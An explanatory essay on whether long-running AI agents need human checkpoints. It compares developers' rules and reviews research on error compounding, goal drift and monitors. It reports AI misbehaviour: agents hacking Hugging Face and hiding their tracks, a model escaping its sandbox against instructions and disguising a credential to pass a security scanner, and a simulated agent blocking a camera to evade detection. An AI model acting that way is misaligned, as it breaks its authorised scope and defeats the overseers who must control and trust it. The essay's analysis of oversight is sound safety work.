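# Human checkpoints as a limit on long-running autonomous AI agents

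## The rule, its terms and how three developers have written it

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal and chooses the steps itself. It may read files, write and run programs, search the web and send messages from morning until evening without further input from the person who assigned the work. Developers and their customers therefore have to decide when a person should step in. One possible rule is that an agent may not pursue a long-horizon goal, meaning one that takes many dependent steps over hours, days or longer, unless a person reviews the work at set points, called human checkpoints, and decides whether it continues. The agent stops at each checkpoint until someone able to judge the work has decided.

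Supporters of the rule point out that an early mistake in a long task carries into all the work that depends on it, and that an agent that starts doing something nobody asked for can do more of it the longer nobody checks. Opponents answer that an agent gets nothing done while it waits for a sleeping engineer, that reviewers who face many requests soon approve them unread (approval fatigue), and that software can monitor a run more closely than a person can. In September 2026, Microsoft AI, the part of Microsoft that builds the company's own models, published a draft code of conduct centred on human control. OpenAI and Anthropic had already written their own rules for long tasks, and the three companies differ on what should make an agent stop.

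### A migration that takes three days

Suppose a retailer keeps its orders in a database whose maker will soon stop supporting it. Its engineers ask a coding agent to move everything to a new one, which they expect to take three days. On Monday the agent reads the retailer's programs and lists every place they use the old database. On Tuesday it rewrites those places and runs tests. On Wednesday it copies the customers' records across, switches the live website to the new database and deletes the old one. Each stage depends on the one before, so if on Monday the agent overlooks a small program that records refunds, that program will still be writing to the old database on Wednesday, and the agent will delete the refund records along with it.

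The three days are one run, a continuous stretch of an agent's work on a goal from the start until it finishes or stops. Before the run begins, the engineers grant an authorised scope, which sets the goals the agent may pursue and the tools, data and time it may use. For the migration, the scope might cover the order system's code and data for 72 hours. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions and can cut it off. The engineers may also use an automated monitor, often a second AI model, which watches the run and can flag or pause it without human involvement. Such a pause becomes a human checkpoint only when a person reviews the case and makes a decision.

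A person could step into this run at several points. With plan approval, the engineers would ask for the agent's plan on Monday morning and accept or change it before work begins. With an action gate, the agent would stop before every action of a particular kind, such as deleting a database. With a timed checkpoint, it would stop at six every evening, whatever it was doing. The 24 hours between two of these stops are the checkpoint interval, which engineers can also measure in steps taken or money spent. Programmers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a program's state, and machine-learning researchers use it for a saved copy of a model's weights. Saved copies let someone return to an earlier state but don't require anyone to review the work, so a run can produce hundreds of them without having any human checkpoints.

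### How long a task agents can complete

Whether the migration is a realistic assignment depends on how much work an agent can do before it fails. A widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

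p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the model's chance of completing it, h the 50% time horizon, and β a number that fixes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. With β set to 1 for illustration, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete a 4-hour task 80% of the time, a 16-hour task half the time and a 72-hour task 18% of the time.

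The horizon has lengthened fast. METR's January 2026 table, published with *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision of its measurement, lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026. A modelling correction in March 2026 lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat high.

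METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it passes, but its set has few tasks that take a person longer than two working days. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, the point where the curve crosses one half depends on a few results, and a small change in those results or in the modelling changes the estimate a lot. In June 2026 METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust either.

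The numbers are also hard to compare with the migration because they measure human working time, whereas the retailer's three days are the agent's running time. An agent may finish in one hour what takes a person ten, or it may spend half the night waiting for tests, so three days of running could correspond to anything from a few days of an engineer's work to many weeks. METR's tasks also have a clear goal and a fixed scoring method, while the retailer's refunds program is undocumented. The horizon therefore does not establish whether an agent would manage this migration. It does establish that developers can hand over work that would take a skilled person a day or more, although agents will often fail at it.

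### Microsoft AI's draft Code

Microsoft AI published a first draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026, when it opened a public consultation with the post *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The work had taken five to six months, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, which carried a Reuters interview with Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive. Suleyman described the Code as a kind of constitution for the company's future models. He tied its urgency to a July 2026 incident in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform for AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks.

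Microsoft's provisions that bear on long runs are called Human Control Requirements. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* gives the fullest press account of them. A model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and it must stay within its authorised scope. It may not set its own goals, expand its own access, bypass restrictions in its environment, hide the traces of its actions from human auditors or continue autonomous work after its authorisation expires. Origo's *A Microsoft meghúzta a vörös vonalat* (2026) adds that a model may not resume work on its own once a task is over.

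Most of this applies easily to the migration. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent lacks permission to read one of the tables, and it finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file. Using the password would raise its own access, so the agent must not use it. If a firewall blocks a download, the agent must not look for another route, and it must not delete the log of its own commands to tidy up. If it finds a security flaw in the payment page, it may report the flaw but not fix it, because nobody gave it that goal. Microsoft AI also expects a model to use only the access that the task needs. That would apply even if the engineers had carelessly granted more.

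According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), Microsoft also commits to not allowing communication that goes beyond plain human understanding, either in a model's chain of thought (the working text it produces on the way to an answer) or in its exchanges with other agents. The aim is to let researchers or automated systems monitor how the models work. A reviewer at a human checkpoint would also need communication they can understand, because they would have to judge two days of work from some record of it.

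Microsoft AI also fixes an order of authority. The Code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organisation that builds a service on the model or deploys it), and then the user's instructions. Operators and users can adapt a model's behaviour, Help Net Security reports, but they cannot override the Human Control Requirements or the Absolute Constraints, a list of prohibited uses such as help with chemical or biological weapons. In the migration, the retailer's IT department might be the operator and one of its engineers the user. The engineer should not be able to talk the agent out of an evening stop that the department requires, but can ask for one if the department requires none. Neither may set up an agent that ignores an order to stop. Microsoft AI acknowledges that some authorised organisations, such as those in defensive cybersecurity or national security, may need capabilities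 that ordinary configuration does not offer, but Help Net Security mentions no loosening of the Human Control Requirements for them.

Another rule applies near the end of a run. A model that cannot complete a task without breaking the Code should fail the task, according to Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'*, and any violation counts as a failure however useful the result. Suppose the agent's 72 hours run out while it is copying the last tenth of the customers' records. Another forty minutes would finish the job, and a partly copied database would inconvenience everyone. Training that rewards only completion would favour carrying on, but under the Code the agent should leave the migration unfinished. In a similar test in Microsoft's planned evaluation programme, the model must halt a file transfer and must not undo completed steps on its own initiative.

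As Help Net Security describes it, the draft requires autonomous work to stop when its authorisation expires, and the agent needs a new authorisation from a person to continue. This is not a rule that long-horizon goals need periodic human review. Help Net Security's list contains no timed checkpoint, plan approval, maximum run length or separate treatment of long-horizon goals. An authorisation that expired every evening would work as a timed checkpoint if someone competent examined the work before renewing it, but the expiry alone does not oblige anyone to do so. The retailer could also authorise all 72 hours at once, or a month, and the agent would meet the requirement even if nobody had seen its work before the old database was gone.

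InfoCom puts the length of the Code at 37 pages, so the draft may contain a stricter provision on long-horizon goals that a news summary left out. InfoCom also reports that Microsoft wants its systems to remain under meaningful human oversight and control, and leaving an agent unattended for three days with a company's order records seems to fit poorly with that. But such a general standard doesn't tell an engineer when to stop the agent or how to test whether the stop was adequate. Microsoft AI seems aware of the difficulty. Among the questions it put to the public, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, is "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" Another asks what changes when several agents work together. This matters for the migration because an agent might hand the testing to a second agent, and somebody has to decide whether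 the second agent's authority ends when the first one's does.

Microsoft AI has been more forthcoming about what developers must give up to keep humans in control. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company rejects a race towards an unrestricted, all-purpose superintelligence if that would undermine human control, even if this means giving up some capability, generality or autonomy. The position predates the Code. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported Suleyman's view that developers will have to give up some capability so that people can stay in control, which he called "a very tough tradeoff". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the Microsoft AI essay that sets out the underlying idea, Suleyman rejects any "unbounded and unlimited entity with high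 degrees of autonomy". These statements do not specify how much autonomy should be given up. A developer willing to give up some could review every long run each evening, or could let an agent run for three days without inspection so long as it would have stopped on request.

As of early October 2026, the Code does not govern any model. Microsoft AI has not trained its current models on it, and NDTV Profit reports that the company describes it as a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how models behave. The company concedes that written objectives alone cannot ensure alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend, and that models may behave differently in ambiguous or novel situations. The six-week consultation ends on 26 October. Microsoft AI plans to publish a revision towards the end of the year and use it in development from 2027.

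### OpenAI's timer and Anthropic's judgement

OpenAI came closer to a timed stop in the September 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company added a passage on complex or long-running work with real-world consequences. Under this passage, such work needs a scope of autonomy that both the user and the assistant understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including time and money spent, and when the assistant should ask a question or report before it proceeds. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, a time by which the assistant must stop acting or at least pause until someone renews its permission. The user and the assistant can agree on the scope in conversation, or it can follow from the setting, as when a company places the model in a pipeline that allows only certain actions.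 If the assistant cannot reach the goal within the scope, it should seek a wider one or conclude that it cannot do the task satisfactorily.

For the retailer, this moves much of the human work to Monday morning. The engineer and the agent would agree that the agent may rewrite code and copy data, that it may spend up to a certain sum on computing, and that it will stop on Thursday at nine. This differs slightly from Microsoft AI's draft. The Human Control Requirements, as Help Net Security describes them, cover what a model must do once an authorisation expires, whereas OpenAI's passage requires an expiry. However, OpenAI sets no maximum length. A three-day timer satisfies the passage and leaves the migration unreviewed until the old database is gone, unless the engineer also asks for check-ins. The passage includes check-ins as something to agree on but does not prescribe how often they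 should happen. An unstated timer, which the agent must infer from the setting, is weaker still, because the agent may infer a different limit from the one the engineer intended.

Anthropic gives more weight to the time lost by stopping. In its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models, Anthropic writes that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can take a great deal of time, and that Claude should look for reasonable ways to avoid the delay. Claude can find a way to ask a person a question and keep working productively in the meantime, or it can make its choices clear and reversible so that a person can correct them later. In the migration, if the agent stops at six in the evening and an engineer reads its report at nine the next morning, each stop takes fifteen hours, and two such stops add thirty hours to a run of 72.

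In the same guidance, Anthropic asks for special caution about destructive actions. Mistakes spread further when a model works autonomously, and Anthropic considers a pause for human confirmation most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. A Claude agent that followed this would work through Monday and Tuesday night, leave a question about whether the refunds program is still in use, arrange the code to accommodate either answer, and stop before the deletion. This is in effect an action gate, and it depends on the model recognising the action as destructive. That is easy when the agent is about to delete a database, but harder when it is converting a column of dates that two programs have been filling in different formats, because nothing in the command looks destructive and the damage may surface only weeks later. A timer doesn't depend on this recognition,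 though it will also stop the agent when there is little worth reviewing.

Under the constitution, if Claude notices that nobody is aware a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close, or it should at least seek human attention before continuing. When a missing permission or a failed test blocks the task, Anthropic would rather have Claude report that it cannot do the task as specified than bypass a safeguard, which comes close to Microsoft AI's rule on failing the task. Anthropic also gives very high priority to Claude not undermining legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic and Microsoft AI thus agree on most of what an agent should do once somebody tries to stop it, but they differ on how hard it should try to keep working until then.

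The table below applies the three texts to the migration. The entries are inferences from the rules, and the Microsoft AI column is based on press descriptions of the draft.

| | Microsoft AI's draft Code | OpenAI's Model Spec (September 2025) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the migration agent would do | Work within the access and time granted; leave the job unfinished if finishing would break the Code | Settle goals, side effects, check-ins and an end time, then work within them | Keep working, ask questions along the way and keep its choices reversible |
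| What triggers a stop | An order to stop; the end of the authorisation; no way forward within the rules | An order to stop; the timer; an agreed check-in; a need to exceed the scope | An order to stop; a destructive action about to happen; signs that nobody knows the run is still going |
| Who may waive it | Nobody may waive the duty to stop; whoever grants the authorisation can renew it | An authorised user may extend the timer or widen the scope, but some time limit must remain | The operator or user may approve the deletion in advance; neither may direct the agent to resist a legitimate shutdown |

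The three texts differ most clearly if the engineer types "finish it, and don't wait for me" on Monday and then leaves for a week. Under Microsoft AI's draft, the authorisation would arguably last as long as the task, and the agent could carry out the deletion if the instructions included it. An agent that followed OpenAI's passage would still need a time limit, might infer one from the three-day estimate, and would stop when that time ran out. A Claude agent would have to judge whether the engineer's words covered destroying the only other copy of the orders, and might well stop and ask. Under all three readings, nobody would come back to check the agent's list of programs on Monday evening, when adding the one that records refunds would take a few minutes. An organisation that wants that check has to write it into the authorised scope, which all three texts allow.

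## Deciding whether a long-running agent needs checkpoints

The retailer could lose fifteen hours a night to an evening stop, so its engineers need a reason to expect a reviewer to find something worth the delay. Supporters of checkpoints give four reasons. Small errors multiply over many dependent steps. Agents lose track of their instructions. An agent that works towards a distant goal may benefit from gaining resources and avoiding correction. And people seldom know everything they want when a run begins. The evidence is uneven, and some of it supports improving the software at least as much as adding a human stop.

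### Errors multiply over many steps

Suppose every step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody repairs a failed step. An agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, 100 dependent steps all succeed about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

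H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent's chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps if its accuracy on each step (p) is 99%, and after 693 steps if p is 99.9%. Supporters of checkpoints worry about this decline, but the same arithmetic explains why small gains in accuracy let agents take on much longer tasks.

A check partway through saves work because it limits how much an error can spoil. Suppose a reviewer looks at the 100-step task after every 25 steps, catches every error and sends the agent back to the last approved point. If the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it will take about 129 steps on average to finish. With one check at the end and a fresh start after each failure, it will take about 273. But automatic tests that caught every error would save just as much. Compounding errors are therefore a reason to check during the run, but they justify a human check only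 where software would miss the error. In the migration, the tests will not catch the missing refunds program if nobody wrote a test for refunds.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's measurements. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, counted in minutes of human working time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute, if it has not failed yet, stays the same throughout the task. The 50% time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

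S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the horizon at 80% reliability is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon at 99% about a seventieth.

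In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times. Ord thought the discrepancy for the best model of the time was within the noise, but he changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to the data. The curve's extra parameter, k, equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is less than 1 if the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

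The choice of curve matters a lot for very short and very long tasks. The table uses the example of an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Curve | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | 72-hour task | Longest task completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 50% | 4% | 14 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 18% | 50 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 80% | 50% | 18% | 10 minutes |

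Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Even the claim that the hazard falls is now in doubt. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate drops quickly at first, while it is failing the hard tasks, and then more slowly, because most of its remaining successes are on the easy ones. The combined curve looks like a falling hazard even though the hazard is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve alone is not enough to tell whether the hazard falls within tasks or only differs between them.

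Repeated runs of the same task can help, because if an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, its results reflect differences between tasks. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the results pointed towards a rising hazard, but in the newer dataset the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human times. Zhao's single-author preprint also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

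An engineer therefore can't use these curves to decide whether Monday or Wednesday needs closer attention. But on all three, the imaginary agent has less than a one-in-five chance of completing a 72-hour task, which is reason enough to want some check before the end.

The hazard might rise partly because models copy their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to look up a word at every turn and keep a running total. The task needs no planning, and most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. Even so, the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy for the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the models' past answers to include more or fewer errors. Models made more errors at turn 100 when their history contained more, and larger models showed the same effect.

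However, models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided this, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and the leading agents now reason this way. The adding task is also much simpler than a database migration, and its scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake. The experiment shows how earlier errors can cause later ones, but it is weak evidence that this is a serious problem for current agents.

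### Instructions fade during long runs

A migration agent might complete every step correctly and still do something the engineers did not want. Goal drift is an agent's movement away from the goal in its original instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a stock-trading simulation in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. Each agent managed a fictional firm's money and had one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news and emails that favoured the other goal, though none ordered it to switch. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible) by comparing the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal with the share in a run without this pressure.

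When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more emphatic instruction to pursue only the assigned goal cut drift sharply. In a harder version, the agent pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to reducing emissions on its own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell ones it already held. Across the models, failing to undo earlier work was more common than buying the wrong stocks.

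To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and the agents drifted little. They drifted more when the researchers replaced only the agents' own earlier messages with nonsense. This suggests that the agents' tendency to continue their past behaviour mattered more than their distance from the original instruction, but most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

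In the same simulation, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found essentially no drift over 30 steps under pressure in newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Some recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but left the old holdings in place. Similarly, if a second agent takes over the retailer's migration on Tuesday night, it may continue a mistaken approach that it would not have chosen itself.

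Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied a task closer to office work than a trading game with two opposed goals. They gave coding agents 12 successive requests in a small codebase. A standing instruction told the agents to favour one value over another, and the code comments contained arguments against it. When the instruction put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini never violated it at the first request but did so in every run by the ninth. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never violated it. Pressure away from security had much less effect on both models. Some owners might welcome an agent that leans towards security, but a supervisor who checked only GPT-5 mini's first piece of work would have concluded that it was following instructions.

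An agent can also lose an instruction in a more ordinary way, when the text containing it is deleted. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the harness usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction on a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

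In the same experiments, the two models with the largest context windows scored about as well however often the harness compacted their work. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that someone stated once in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else. The retailer's agent could therefore do the migration very well even though it had forgotten the instruction not to touch the refunds table.

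Prohibitions can also weaken before any summary removes them. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging session with Mistral Large 3. By the thirteenth turn, the model included a required incident number in every response but broke a ban on bullet points in 63% of them, so an engineer who checked only for the number would have missed the violations.

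Much of this can be fixed without a reviewer, by having the harness put the original rules back after every summary. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never lost control when the summaries kept their constraints, but did so at a rate of 87% when the summaries left them out. An organisation that knows its agents lose instructions should fix the summaries before it adds a reviewer. A reviewer is more useful when the rule was never in a form that software could preserve, or when the agent remembers the rule but has begun to interpret it differently.

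### Long-run goals can reward control

The most serious argument for limits on autonomy concerns agents more capable than today's. Michael Cohen and colleagues made it in *Science* in 2024 about what they called long-term planning agents, which would plan over long periods far better than people can. An agent that optimises over months may gain a great deal by acquiring money or access, because resources help with almost any goal, whereas an agent that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from resources it would use next month. The long-term agent would also lose everything it expected to achieve later if people corrected it or switched it off. If it is capable enough, its best available plan may then be to deceive its supervisors or remove their control. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) relates the argument and its conclusion that regulators should not permit anyone to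 build dangerously capable agents of this kind.

Such an agent is hard to test. Letting it show its worst behaviour in the real world is dangerous, and in a laboratory it might recognise the test and behave well until its release. These arguments concern systems that do not yet exist, and the conclusion depends on how developers train them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources and continued operation can help a system achieve other goals, but deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

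A ban on building such agents also differs from reviewing their work every evening. Osogami proposes something closer to a checkpoint, a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow T. This assumes that risk grows gradually with the length of the sequence, so that one more action never makes much difference. Also, if an agent stored a plan in a file and resumed it after each stop, the limit would restrict its actions without shortening its planning.

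Some experimental support comes from a training method. Farquhar and colleagues' *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what a model learns to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose actions that raise the total of its present and future rewards. Under MONA it learns to maximise only

r_I + r_A

for the current action, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The model can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. A hidden plan that pays off ten steps later earns nothing, because the later reward does not count towards the earlier steps.

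In one of the experiments, a simulated agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole, although its designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others undetected. With MONA, it pushed in a single box. The overseer had no reason to approve of blocking the camera, and the extra reward came too late to reinforce it.

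The MONA experiment is only indirect evidence for stopping a run at checkpoints. MONA changes the habits a model learns in training, whereas a checkpoint interrupts a model that already has its habits. An agent that had learned to pursue long-run reward would not unlearn this at a checkpoint, and it might plan around the review. MONA's overseer also judges every action during training, while a reviewer at a checkpoint may see one report on thousands of actions. The experiment does support the narrower claim that an agent has less reason to hide a plan when people approve its individual steps than when it is rewarded for the final result.

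### People add to their goals as they go

Even an agent that made no mistakes and forgot nothing could migrate the wrong data. On Tuesday afternoon, the retailer's finance department might mention that it must keep seven years of order history. The engineers had assumed three when they instructed the agent on Monday, and nobody involved knew otherwise. A stop on Tuesday evening would give the engineers a natural moment to tell the agent about the requirement and see which of its choices are affected.

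Experiments rarely test this, because their designers fix the goal in advance. Salle and colleagues make the same complaint about coding benchmarks, where agents work towards a fixed goal without hearing from a user. In real sessions, much of the text is instructions people give along the way.

The drift experiments also suggest that some agents that appear to abandon their goal may be guessing at one their owner only partly described. Menon and colleagues compared an instruction that told agents to use their entire budget, including stocks they already held, with one that left this out. GPT-5 mini followed the goal reliably under the explicit wording but had trouble under the vaguer one.

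Software is least able to replace a human checkpoint for this reason, because a monitor can't compare the work with a requirement that nobody has stated. This reason also has the weakest evidence, since none of these experiments compared runs with and without a human checkpoint to see whether people used it to correct their instructions. The finance department doesn't need a scheduled checkpoint if someone can message the agent on Tuesday afternoon. A checkpoint helps when people would notice the missing requirement only on seeing the work.

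### OpenAI's long-horizon model and the case for monitors

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how its staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, but OpenAI says it also behaved in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not revealed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying.

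In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment and then published the result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it. In another case, the model went looking for other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

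OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company concluded that approving or blocking individual actions was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable-looking steps could produce a result that nobody would have approved. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which fits the experiments on fading rules. Training the models specifically to remember instructions kept them within those instructions for longer.

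Besides that training, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, made it easier for users to inspect a run, and added an automated monitor that reads the whole run as it progresses. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

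This is the best case for doing without scheduled human stops, because a developer whose real long-running agent broke its limits responded with training and monitoring rather than a timer that made a person look at every run. A monitor runs through the night, takes little time when nothing is wrong, and can act sooner than a scheduled check. The escape to GitHub took about an hour, so an engineer who arrived at six in the evening could easily have found the result already public. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar case for an automated supervisor that corrects an agent while it works, because a check at the end may find the drift only after the agent has done a lot of work in the wrong direction.

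Newer models also stay on task under the pressure that made earlier ones drift, and reasoning models mostly avoid repeating their own errors. If this continues, reviewers will find fewer and fewer problems at fixed checkpoints, which will still take the same number of hours.

OpenAI still has a user decide what happens after the monitor pauses a run, so the pause can serve as a human checkpoint. Someone has to be available when a run pauses, and the run waits until they answer.

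The evidence that the monitor works is also limited. OpenAI tested it on a small number of situations that resembled the incidents that prompted its design, and a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour. The company published no figures for how often the monitor misses something or raises a false alarm. Its account of the disguised credential shows that a persistent model can find what an automated check misses. A second model that reads the whole run is much harder to fool than a scanner that searches for a pattern, but OpenAI had only several weeks of limited use to judge how much harder.

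Even if the monitor caught every violation, it could still miss the migration agent's failure to account for the refunds program. OpenAI designed the monitor to look for signs that a model is bypassing a constraint or boundary, but this agent stays within its access, follows its instructions and deletes a database that it has permission to delete. An engineer who knows the business might notice within minutes that the refunds program is missing from the list. A better monitor could check whether a plan looks complete, but it would need knowledge that only that engineer may have.

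Automated monitors should therefore check continuously for forbidden or suspicious behaviour, which people do slowly and badly. A scheduled stop for human review is worthwhile for catching errors that break no rule and for identifying requirements that nobody wrote down, if the reviewer knows enough to recognise them. If nobody available does, the stop will do little except delay the work.

### Four questions to ask before a run

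An organisation can usually decide whether an agent needs checkpoints by asking how long the agent will run, whether its actions can be undone, what it can access, and how soon anyone would notice a fault without a checkpoint.

Engineers should compare the task's length, in human working time rather than the agent's running time, with the length of task the agent can complete reliably. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and METR's older ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, its 80% horizon is roughly three to four hours of skilled human work. A longer task has a substantial chance of containing a serious error.

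How much harm an error does depends on whether it can be undone. An agent that writes tests in a private copy of the code can waste a night, but the engineers can delete its work in the morning. Once an agent has published a result or deleted the only copy of a record, finding the error may no longer help. The agent's access determines how far the damage can spread, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how far unattended agents can reach. An agent that can only read public documents needs much less supervision than one with an administrator's password for the customer database.

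Then the engineers should ask who or what would reveal a fault without a scheduled checkpoint. A failed test might reveal it within a minute, a monitor within an hour, and a customer asking about a missing refund after three weeks. A human checkpoint adds little, even to a run that lasts for days, if the fault would be found while it is still easy to repair. But someone should check the agent's work before it does anything irreversible if the fault would otherwise be found only afterward.

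An agent that spends the night summarising public research papers can run without a human checkpoint. Its work may take a person days, but it can do little damage and its owner will read the summaries anyway. The migration agent needs a checkpoint because it works through a long chain of dependent steps, has access to customers' records and finishes by deleting the old database. The first sign of the missing refunds program may come from a customer after that deletion.

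## Settling what counts as a human checkpoint

Suppose the retailer requires a human checkpoint every evening of its migration. At six on Monday, the harness emails the engineer in charge to say that the first day's work is complete and that replying "stop" will halt the run. The engineer is on a train and misses the message, so the agent works through the night. The retailer can now claim that it held an evening review, even though nobody looked at the work. Its definition of a checkpoint should exclude this email but still include the different ways a person can usefully step in.

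In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they set out four things a person needs to do that. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) turns these ideas into questions about the approval steps in software that runs coding agents.

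Neither work defines a checkpoint as such. The following five conditions combine their ideas with official guidance from Singapore and are stricter in places:

1. The agent actually stops.
2. The person sees enough to judge the work.
3. The person has the time and competence to judge it.
4. A refusal or a change takes effect.
5. Silence does not count as consent.

### Where the conditions come from

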